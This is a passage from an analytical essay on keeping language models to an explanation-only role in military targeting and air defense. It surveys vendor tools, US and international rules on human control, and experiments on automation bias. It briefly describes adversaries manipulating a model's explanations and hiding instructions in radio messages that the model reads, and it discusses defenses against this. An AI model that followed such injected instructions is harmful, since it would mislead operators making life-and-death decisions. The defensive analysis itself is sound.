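
The need for speed adds to the pressure to use models for more than explanation. Military planners describe combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the side that completes it faster has an advantage. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told ABC 17 News that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders and their staffs must get through this loop. Explanation speeds up orienting. Once orienting takes seconds, deciding is the slow step, and the natural next purchase is a tool that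 proposes an answer. Hegseth did not distinguish between explaining and proposing when he told a Senate committee that AI's advantage applied to "domain awareness, targeting cycles, you name it", as Lee reported in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).

A tool reported in June 2026 uses AI agents and aims to give US commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*). Offering options is at least the second of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation. Such a tool could improve decisions if it showed a commander a less destructive alternative that the staff had missed. But a commander who receives options in seconds may feel pressed to choose just as quickly. Tucker also notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

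The agent tool and Maven show that armed forces want more than explanation. There is no public evidence that either system was first limited to explanation, so neither can be used as an example of a system drifting from explaining to recommending. To demonstrate such drift, researchers would need to follow one system from its first approved role through later updates.

The Israeli defense company Elbit Systems presents a project called Genforce Combat AI in *AI Isn’t the Future of Combat. It’s Already in the Loop*. Separate AI agents cover fields such as radar, communications and logistics, and the system combines their analyses for an operator, who can question it in ordinary language. The company aims to progress from displaying information to explaining its meaning, "and from explanation to recommending action". Operators would still be responsible for checking the recommendations and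 making the decisions.

This is marketing material that gives no test results and names no armed force using the system, but it is useful evidence of how a vendor thinks about the boundary between explanation and recommendation. Elbit treats explanation as a stage on the way to recommendation and sees no conflict between that progression and keeping people in the loop.

Elbit also says that the operator receives "not raw data but a refined output". This would make checking harder for the operator, as it was for the people who saw only explanations in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. However, Elbit says recommendations must rest on data that operators can understand, so its design may let them open the underlying sources, but the company does not describe how.

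A senior director at Elbit gives a commercial reason for including explanations: "Explainability is what turns automation into trust — and trust into adoption." Lee and See advised designers to aim for appropriate trust, which sometimes means less trust. A vendor that values explanations because they help get a system adopted has little reason to prefer ones that make operators hesitate.

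## What military doctrine and international talks require

Rules could limit a language model to explanation even where suppliers and buyers want it to do more. Governments have written many texts on human control over force, but most of their detailed requirements concern weapons. A language model that writes three sentences for an officer is not obviously a weapon or part of one, so it is unclear which of these texts apply to it.

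### Where the US directive draws the edge of a weapon system

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention, while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets an operator has selected. The directive allows both kinds, so it does not require a human in the loop.

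The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". It relies on the department's dictionary, which defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with all the related equipment, services and personnel they need to be self-sufficient.

Under that definition, whether the directive covers an explaining model depends on where engineers put it. Suppose the model in the air defense case runs on a separate laptop that receives a copy of the track data. The battery can detect, classify and fire without the laptop, so the directive probably doesn't cover the model. If a contractor instead builds the same model into the firing console, with its text beside the hostile label, and the Army trains crews to read the text before they fire, the model becomes part of the equipment and the operator's display, which the directive regulates. The officer reads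 the same three sentences in both cases, and they are equally likely to mislead.

An intelligence officer at a headquarters might ask a model why a building is on a target list, and an aircraft might strike the building the next day. On most readings, the directive covers the aircraft's weapons but not the officer's conversation with the model.

The directive allows much more than explanation, even inside a weapon system. It counts systems as semi-autonomous if they identify potential targets, alert operators to them and prioritize selected targets, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The directive therefore distinguishes supporting a decision from making it, and has no category for explanation alone.

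Semi-autonomous systems are also exempt from the directive's toughest procedure, in which three senior officials must approve a weapon before development and three must approve it again before it enters service. Most batteries like the one at the port would be exempt even if they had an automatic mode, because the exemption also covers supervised systems that defend staffed installations against sudden attacks.

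### What the directive would ask of an explaining model

An explaining model inside a weapon system would need an operator display that is "readily understandable to trained operators" and gives clear feedback on the system's status. One example is a warning that a launcher would fire as soon as the crew brought it to ready, which might have saved the F/A-18 in 2003.

But the directive also suggests that the display show operators what they need to do. A line such as "Return the launcher to standby to prevent firing" would do this well, but it would break an explanation-only rule because it proposes an action. To follow both rules, a designer would have to use ordinary software to display such instructions, without involving the language model.

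The directive also calls for technology and data that the staff concerned can understand, audit and explain. Staff must be able to explain the machine themselves, so an explanation generated by the machine is not enough. A crew that can only repeat what a language model wrote about the classifier cannot explain the classifier. To explain it, someone would need independent evidence, such as a record of how the classifier's score changes when engineers change one fact about an aircraft.

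Testing has to be realistic and allow for enemies who adapt. Tests of a model that explains should include attempts to manipulate its explanations. An attacker who learned that the model always mentions nearby thunderstorms could approach beside one, so that the officer would read an innocent reason for the aircraft leaving the corridor.

None of this tests whether explanations make officers' decisions better or worse. The directive does not mention automation bias. It comes closest in the senior review, where officials must verify that displays, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgment. That demonstration could include wrong labels and misleading explanations, but the directive does not say what it should contain, and the review would rarely apply to a model limited to explanation.

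The department's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, cover its AI in general, so they still provide some protection when a model falls outside the directive. One of them requires "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses. "Explain tracks to the officer, and never rank or recommend" would be a well-defined use. A tester could count every ranked list as a failure, but the principles set no limit on the number of failures.

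The word "appropriate" leaves a similar gap. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States said in 2016 that it had left the standard vague on purpose because the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive doesn't explain what level is appropriate or who decides. The phrase "positive human control," used in Patriot units, had the same weakness.

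Some flexibility is justified, because a minimum review time that suited an image analyst would make a missile-defense battery useless against a missile that arrives in ten seconds. But without any minimum, a commander could call a ninety-second review of one screen appropriate, and nothing in the directive would clearly contradict this.

### Speed and a revision that is due

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for deploying new models within 30 days of their release. It treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not fully do what people intend. One of its projects applies AI agents to battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Limiting language models to explanation would conflict with the strategy's aim of automating this work faster.

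The 30-day target would also make careful testing hard. The directive requires new tests of weapon systems after software changes, to check that critical safety features still work. A new language model in the firing console would need such tests, and 30 days leaves little time to run them with real crews. The directive does not require these tests for a model on the separate laptop.

In June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) required government agencies to speed up their use of AI for intelligence and combat, and to do so responsibly. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. That period ended by late September, but no revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

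Just Security argues that the revision should say where AI that advises commanders belongs. Its example is "agentic warfare", a term the company Scale AI uses for agents that combine incoming data and propose courses of action. It is unclear how the current definitions apply to such agents. The war in Iran showed that AI already affects steps before and after anyone aims a weapon, so a policy about individual weapon systems may leave out many important uses of AI.

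A revision that covered decision support would apply the same testing rules to a model used for explanation as to a classifier. The revision would not necessarily limit the model to explanation, because the Pentagon could regulate recommendations without forbidding them.

### Meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners want a different standard, called meaningful human control. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether new weapons would be lawful. It has argued that people have no real control if they press a fire button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation.

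Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the phrase into a philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They count the people, machines and organizations involved as one system, and set two conditions for meaningful human control over it:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** its actions trace back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

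One way to test tracking is to change a relevant reason and see whether the outcome changes. In the air defense case, the most important reason to hold fire is that the aircraft is full of civilians. But an attacker that left the corridor, descended and stayed silent would have led to the same three sentences. An officer who relied on them would fire on either aircraft, so the battery as a whole would fail the tracking condition even if the officer reasoned perfectly from the sentences.

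A single mistake does not prove that the condition has failed, because people can have control and still be unlucky, for example if an airline files the wrong flight plan. The condition concerns how the system responds across a range of cases, so researchers can test it. They could show crews matched airliners and attackers, with and without explanations, and measure how often the crews decide to fire on the attacker but not the airliner.

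Tracing depends on what people know about the system. The officer would need to know that the model receives no weather data and that its sentences may not be the classifier's reasons. The model's designer may know both, but does not know that there is a storm tonight. The officer may know about the storm and assume the model has already taken it into account. A permanent line on the display saying "This explanation does not use weather data" would give an officer who knows about the storm the other fact needed to save the airliner.

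Faithful explanations help mainly with tracing, because they give the officer a correct understanding of the classifier. They help with tracking only if they also lead the officer to the facts that distinguish an airliner from an attacker.

A model can meet or fail the two conditions whether it explains or recommends. One that recommends "hold fire" after checking the weather and the flight schedule could meet both if the officer using it knows its weaknesses, while one that only explains but leaves out the storm could fail both. The requirement for meaningful human control therefore applies to a model that only explains, since the model is part of the wider system, and limiting the model to explanation does not automatically satisfy that requirement.

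### The American objection to "control"

Human Rights Watch reports that the United States has repeatedly objected to the word "control" in international meetings. The 2023 directive removed several references to control. A Pentagon official said that one deletion was "for technical accuracy", and that people had asked how control differed from judgment. In a working paper for the 2018 Geneva talks, the United States argued that what matters is whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

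This argument has some force, because more manual control does not always mean less harm to civilians. A pilot who drops an unguided bomb controls its release but not where the wind takes it. A guided bomb that steers itself gives the pilot less direct control of its flight but is more likely to hit the intended target.

Human Rights Watch answers that "control" covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm, while "judgment" covers only the mental part. This is a strong reason to keep the word "control" for weapons that act alone, because an operator could correctly judge that a drone is about to hit a bus but be unable to stop it.

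With an explaining model, by contrast, the officer has complete control of the launcher, and the danger is that the text distorts the officer's judgment. "Judgment" is the better word for this case, though the directive that uses it may not apply to the model. The American argument about intentions is less helpful here, because the missile goes exactly where the officer intends, but that intention is based on a mistaken belief about the aircraft.

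### British, Australian and Red Cross positions

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the standards that Australia's partners use. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight". An earlier British policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, combines the two sides of the international argument by promising meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, revised in 2024, require appropriate levels of judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. The British and NATO texts concern AI in defense generally, so they cover a model limited to explanation wherever it is used.

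In March 2026, Australia adopted a defense AI policy that requires AI to be lawful, follow values-based principles and have controls in proportion to the risk. The Cove calls this the right policy but says it does not yet define an operational standard for commanders.

The article illustrates the gap with a scenario similar to the air defense case. An Australian commander receives a strike recommendation from a partner country's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty of them to give advice. The commander asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" No published Australian doctrine specifies which standard applies, so in practice the commander uses whichever one the partner built into the tool.

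The Cove proposes that Australia write a separate standard for each phase of targeting, each tempo and each role of the AI: decision support, recommendation, and recommendation with execution. This is one contributor's proposal, not policy, but it would include the boundary between informing and recommending in doctrine, which the American directive does not. Australia would still have to decide whether a paragraph that leads a commander toward one conclusion counts as support or as a recommendation.

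The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its position on the consequences of a decision rather than the kind of machine involved. Its 2019 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* called for human control and judgment wherever AI contributes to decisions with serious effects on people's lives. The ICRC holds that AI should support human decision-makers, not replace them. This position clearly covers decision support, and an explanation-only model fits its general idea well. But the position is advice to governments, and it would be hard to say when a misleading explanation had replaced an officer's judgment instead of supporting it.

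All of these policies rest on the law of war, which applies to officers regardless of the software they use. An officer must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions before attacking. A language model's explanation does not excuse the officer from taking a feasible precaution, such as opening a weather map.

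### Clauses on automation bias

Two international texts mention automation bias by name. One is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It says that states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding. It applies to a model that only explains because it covers military AI in general.

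Training is probably too narrow a remedy. In a flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, similar training helped with wrong instructions but not with missing alerts. Training might therefore lead an officer to question a false sentence in a model's output but not to notice that something was left out.

The other text comes from the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which a group of government experts has held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that states should take measures to prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". It also calls for "understandable human-machine interfaces" and "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

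The draft does not specify a remedy for automation bias, so training, better displays or slower procedures would all count. The clause applies only to weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. Automation bias can affect the people who activate and supervise these weapons, but it is a more constant problem for people who read a machine's output before every decision, and the draft does not cover the systems they use.

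The clause is also legally weak, because it is among the things states "should" do in addition to their legal obligations. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete the phrase about additional measures and negotiate the text into a binding instrument.

| Text | What it asks for | Does it reach a stand-alone explaining model? |
|---|---|---|
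| US Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Probably not |
| British policy | Appropriate human oversight | Yes |
| NATO principles | Appropriate judgment and care | Yes |
| Australian policy | Lawful use and proportionate controls | Yes |
| Political Declaration | Training against automation bias | Yes |
| Geneva draft of 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgment and control | No |

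The two weapons texts have the most detailed rules on testing, displays and limits on use, but they do not cover a stand-alone model used for explanation. The general principles apply to such a model but leave most of the detail to later guidance.

### The Geneva report of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a final report by consensus. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and "technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

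Paragraph 25 may cover an explaining model even if an officer approves every launch, because it classifies systems by what they can do rather than by how their crews use them. A battery with an automatic mode can fire without further approval, so it may count as a lethal autonomous weapon system even when its crew has chosen semi-automatic mode. If it does, it matters whether the language model is one of its components.

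In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari explains why this is uncertain. Earlier drafts referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. Sari's example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would have been outside the definition. An explaining model would have been outside it for the same reason.

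The final wording is looser. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said it meant the same as before. Sari doubts this, because sensors and analytical software can work with a weapon in changing arrangements that nobody designed as a single system. Read literally, paragraph 25 might include any component that could contribute to the choice of a target. States might then have to review the legality of software that is not itself a weapon, and Sari says it is unclear whether the group intended this.

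An explaining model is a weaker candidate for inclusion than Sari's examples, because its output goes to an officer and not to the weapon. A state would have a good argument for leaving it out, but could hardly make the same argument about the classifier, whose label the battery uses directly in automatic mode.

Governments also disagree about what the report requires of people. Before the report was adopted, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) praised a draft paragraph that spelled out human control and judgment. The paragraph's components included a chain of command in which a person can assess whether an attack is lawful, limits on targets, time and area, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. These limits are sensible for a weapon that acts alone, but a battery could satisfy all of them and its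 officer could still fire at an airliner because of three misleading sentences.

Human Rights Watch also asked that "human" apply to both "judgment" and "control". In a United Nations transcript, Turkey refers to the report's wording as "control and human judgment", where "human" modifies only "judgment". Turkey added that these references set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

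The December 2025 draft is not a reliable guide to everything in the final report. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had made major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Russia welcomed the report and said that human control was important but that each state should choose its form. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the text does not fully reflect the group's progress but is enough to start negotiations.

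### The November conference and the scope of its mandate

Whether to negotiate was a question for the convention's review conference in November 2026. In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. More than 70 states had come to support the text as a basis for negotiations before the conference, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Brazil's statement was about readiness to negotiate, though The Cove describes the 42 states as advocates of meaningful human control, which many of them are.

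The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 developing an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

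The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the agreement a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted that it lacked a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the agreement as watered down.

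The mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems, so decision support could come under it only as a component of such a weapon, by the uncertain route that Sari describes. A system like Maven that ranks a thousand targets for people to approve would fall outside it, as would a language model that explained the list. States could agree to widen the scope, but any state could block this, and several want the group to do less.

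The group needed more than a decade to describe the weapons it was discussing, and decision support includes everything from maps to payroll forecasts, so a treaty that tried to regulate all of it might never be finished. A narrow scope reduces that risk, but it also gives states a reason to have a person approve each strike, because any approval, however cursory, takes the system out of the talks.

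### Whether a human approver makes a strike legitimate

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law at the University of Aberdeen, argues that armed forces already use human approval in this way. She starts from Anthropic's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons. That refusal suggests that a human authorizer is the main safeguard, which Villar thinks is a mistake.

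Deciding whether a target is lawful often requires judgment about a particular situation. For example, a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection from attack only while doing so. Someone has to consider what the civilian is doing at the time, and Villar argues that a general rule written in advance cannot settle the question.

In Villar's account, a decision-support system filters large amounts of data, selects the features it finds relevant and produces profiles of recommended targets. The operator receives a profile without the context that gave the data meaning, and so can approve it but cannot properly assess whether the attack is lawful. The public sees a human in the loop and assumes that someone took care to protect civilians. Villar concludes that the resulting legitimacy is an illusion.

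Villar also complains that debates have focused on control and neglected judgment. The United States has argued for the same change of emphasis, though in different terms.

Villar argues that the automatic production of target profiles undermines judgment, but accepts that systems used for "the mere representation of gathered information" leave people able to make the legal assessment themselves. This exception seems to support an explanation-only role, and it is probably the best legal argument for one. A model that reports an aircraft's course, speed and silence presents information, and the officer still has to decide what it means.

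But a language model that chooses three facts out of hundreds does more than represent information, and Villar objects to target profiles partly because they involve such selection. The exception fits a complete radar display better than a short paragraph. It fits worst when the paragraph explains why a classifier labeled something hostile, because the officer then receives a judgment that has already been made, along with reasons for it.

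Israel's Lavender system shows that Villar's exception can be hard to apply. The journalist Yuval Abraham's 2024 reporting, which The Cove summarizes, described heavy reliance on Lavender's target lists and approvals after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". The exception might cover Lavender as the military describes it, but the system Abraham describes is the kind the argument condemns. Labels such as "database" or "explanation" cannot settle this factual dispute.

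The best reply to Villar, which also applies to Davidovic, is that commanders have always depended on evidence that other people selected. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, after taking feasible steps to verify the target, and commanders don't have to gather the context in person. A person who approves a machine's profile can meet that standard by questioning the profile, opening its sources and rejecting it when the sources don't support it. A system might also improve the assessment by pointing out a school that a tired analyst had missed.

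Villar's claim that decision support "prevents" proper assessment is too strong. Whether it does depends on the display, the time available and the operator's training, and Villar offers no experiment showing that operators generally cannot recover the missing context. The claim that AI does not infer contextual information is also too broad for current language models, which can read a patrol's report or a school's website if given access, though they may not mention the right detail.

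The reply works only where verification is feasible. An approver with 86 seconds per target can verify very little, and in that case Villar is right that approval alone is no evidence that anyone assessed the target.

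## Safeguards that could keep the role narrow, and how to test them

Doctrine does not limit language models to explanation, so a ministry that wants the limit has to build it into the software and the crew's routine. Some safeguards restrict what the model can do or write, and others change how people read its output.

### Limits built into the software

The simplest safeguard is to give the model no write access to the decision system. The model receives a copy of the track data and sends text to a screen, but it cannot change a label or a launcher's settings. This restriction is inexpensive, and engineers can test it by trying to send a command through the model.

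The model's inputs need protection too. If an enemy hid instructions in a radio message that the model later read, the model might follow them and mislead the officer. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, recommends isolating outside data so that it cannot alter the system's behavior. It also gives each AI agent only the tools and data its job requires.

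None of this affects what an honest, well-protected model writes, so designers might also ban language that recommends or ranks options. The best evidence for such a ban comes from *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and decide whether to send medical help or call the police. Some participants had advice from a language model that they had biased to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

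The table shows how the model's advice changed the odds that people called the police. A value of 1 means no effect.

| | Recommendation | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Others, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Others, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |

Without advice, participants treated the groups alike. Biased recommendations made them more likely to call the police on African-American and Muslim men, but biased descriptions did not. However, descriptive wording also weakened the influence of the unbiased model, which only clinicians still detectably followed.

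The hotline participants were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent, so the description pointed to an action almost as clearly as the label "hostile" does. They still felt free to disagree with it. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message did not feel that freedom, perhaps because they were flying a simulated aircraft under pressure, while the hotline participants could reread the call. A ban on language that recommends an action may therefore help the most rushed crews least.

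A word filter can block banned phrases such as "recommend engagement", but it can't detect a one-sided choice of facts. *Owning Decisions* similarly argues that purely descriptive systems leave a person to decide what to do, but the information they provide can still favor some goals over others.

### Fixed fields and symbols

Designers can go further and replace free prose with a fixed format. *Symbolic Mediation of Language-Based Decision Support in Tactical Contexts* (Nias, Baddol and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Howard University that turns a language model's answers into standard military map symbols. One program picks out the objects, locations and conditions mentioned in the text. Another applies fixed rules to match them to symbols from MIL-STD-2525, the US standard that many operators already know. If the text is too vague or incomplete for a reliable match, the program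 displays no symbol, and the operator can infer from the gap that something is missing or ambiguous.

The design has not yet been tested with users. The model's full text stays on the screen beside the symbols, so the prose can still mislead. The symbols can also mislead. One attribute the program extracts is affiliation, meaning whether an object is friendly or hostile. If the text only hints that an aircraft is hostile and the program draws a hostile symbol, the software has chosen a label, which the explanation-only role forbids. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was also looking at a symbol, which did not show how broad the criteria behind it were.

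A plain form would avoid this problem. It could have fields for flight path, change in altitude, replies to identification requests, weather, scheduled flights and the age of the data. In the air defense case, the weather field would show "no data". However, designers must decide in advance which facts matter, and they can get this wrong, as the designers of the Aegis display did when they left out whether an aircraft was climbing.

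### Links to sources and approval gates

Braga and colleagues require every recommendation to come with a justification that the user can trace to the data behind it. An explanation-only model could likewise link each statement to its data. The statement "It has not answered two requests" would link to the log of those requests, and a statement about a building would link to the image and its date. This makes invented facts easier to catch, but it doesn't help with omissions, because there is no link for information the model leaves out. The links also help only if people open them, and in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, explanations made participants less likely to open all the evidence.

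The Brazilian design also has approval gates, where the process stops until a person agrees. Any recommendation that could affect weapons has to pass one. The rules get stricter closer to combat. In administrative work, an agent may freely search routine records, while in tactical work it may only issue alerts and suggestions. The design is conceptual and nobody has built it. It also allows much more than an explanation-only role would, since its agents may recommend routes and rank targets.

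An approval gate is useful only if the person approving knows what their approval will do. The Patriot director who ordered launchers to ready was in effect giving such an approval, but did not know the order would cause a launch.

Braga and colleagues propose measuring how often people override the system and how long they take to approve its output, and they list both under the "cost" of human oversight. This is risky because, if managers try to reduce these measures, a crew that approves everything in two seconds will look like a success.

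### Judging before reading

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 online participants, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and choose a substitute. A simulated AI made a suggestion and explained it, and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

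Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, in which they recorded their own answer first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

| Finding the ingredient when the AI was wrong | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| Answered correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |

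When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people with no AI still did much better. Over all questions, forcing made almost no difference (57% correct, compared with 56%). These averages imply that correct answers fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so forcing also led people to reject some good advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the study supports forcing in general but does not show that recording a judgment first works better than the other two.

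People also tended to give worse ratings to the designs that protected them best. A ministry that let crews choose the display they liked most would probably lose the safeguard.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. Experts may also become too attached to their first answer. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray first made less use of advice that was more accurate than they were.

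In air defense, the officer could tap "hostile", "harmless" or "unsure" before the explanation appears. Ideally, the classifier's label would also stay hidden until then, since an officer who has already seen "hostile, 0.87" is not making an independent judgment. But hiding a warning from a crew that may be under attack is a serious drawback, and many commanders would refuse to do it. The tap would also give investigators a record of what the officer thought before the model wrote anything.

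### Evidence for and against, without a verdict

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that a machine should not defend an answer. Miller compares Bluster, a friend who always tells you what to do and why, with Prudence, a friend who asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller calls Prudence's approach "evaluative AI" and expects it to reduce both overreliance and underreliance, because there is no recommendation to accept or reject.

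Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. They calculated how strongly each feature of the house, such as its age, supported each price:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the feature if it is false)

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that the officer needed in the earlier calculation about alerts. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. For example, if a scheduled flight is due on the same course for 50% of harmless aircraft but only 5% of hostile ones, the ratio for "hostile" is 0.1, so the weight is negative. The weights can be added only if the features are independent. An aircraft that turns away from a storm may leave its corridor and descend for the same reason, and adding both weights would count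 that reason twice.

The model was wrong on half of the 12 houses. "Underreliance" here means disagreeing with the model when it was right.

| What people saw | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against all three prices, with no answer | 53% | 24% |

Hiding the answer reduced overreliance by about 20 points. Showing the evidence on every price kept that benefit and avoided most of the underreliance. The whole task took about 18 minutes in each group. This is good support for an explanation that covers both "hostile" and "harmless", but the participants were not experts. Also, an air defense display would normally show the classifier's label, so the conditions would match the study's only if the display withheld the label.

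Balanced evidence can still lead to the wrong answer. For one house, nearly all the evidence favored a medium price. Everyone in the smaller follow-up study who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium, but the correct answer was high. An officer would have the same problem if the model lacked weather data, because the fact that best supported "harmless" would not appear on either side.

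### Making mistakes cheap to find

People may accept an AI's wrong answers because checking them is too much work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to choose which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its explanation showed a route through a wall.

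A route drawn on the maze reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but not in smaller ones. A written route ("left, up, right") did no better than the answer alone at any maze size, because people had to trace the directions on the maze. In an extra test with 15 people, the drawn route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. People also checked more carefully when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

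A language model's paragraph beside a radar screen is like the written route. It would be easier to check if software drew each claim on the display, for example by marking where the aircraft left the corridor and plotting its altitude over the last four minutes. Ordinary software could also compare the text with the data and highlight conflicts, such as the word "descending" when the recorded altitude was rising. This check would have been valuable on the Vincennes, where crew members reported that an airliner was descending while the ship's own data showed it climbing.

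However, the blue line worked because a program could detect that the route was impossible. The model's three sentences about the airliner are true, so no such check would flag them.

### Which safeguards fit the time available

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured the drawbacks of making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice when time is short. In their main experiment, 316 people chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying written rules. Half saw timers, including one that suggested a limit of 60 seconds per alien. The study's measure of overreliance included accepting medicines that worked but were not the best.

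| | Overreliance | Time per alien |
|---|---|---|
| No timer, AI's answer first | 41% | 76 seconds |
| No timer, own answer first | 36% | 79 seconds |
| Timer, AI's answer first | 59% | 41 seconds |
| Timer, own answer first | 44% | 55 seconds |

Judging first helped most under time pressure, when it reduced overreliance by 15 points and took 14 seconds longer. An officer with ninety seconds might have time for that, but the crew of a short-range system that fires six seconds after detecting a target would not. For such systems, only the technical limits work as safeguards during the engagement.

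Miller recommends presenting evidence for and against each possibility when decisions are infrequent and there is time to explore the options. That fits an analyst reviewing a building better than an officer watching a radar. For an officer with ninety seconds, a short form and marks on the radar display are more realistic than a set of linked documents.

Habits formed under time pressure can also last. In a separate experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues alternated blocks with and without a timer. Once people had worked with the timer, they kept working quickly without it. Crews who train mainly on rapid engagements may therefore skim explanations even when they have several minutes.

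### A test that a defense ministry could run

Evidence from meals, houses and mazes cannot show how a particular crew will respond to a particular model. A ministry could find out by having operators judge the same tracks in three conditions: the radar display alone, the display with the classifier's label, and the display with both the label and the language model's explanation. It would take five steps:

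1. Collect recorded and simulated tracks whose true identity the testers know, including airliners that behave oddly and attackers that imitate airliners.
2. Give some tracks wrong labels, with some harmless aircraft labeled hostile and some hostile ones labeled harmless.
3. Have the model write its explanations with the instructions and data it will have in service. Nobody should edit them or pick the best.
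4. Assign each operator at random to one condition, and use every track in all three.
5. Apply realistic time limits, and record whether the operator fires and which sources the operator opens.

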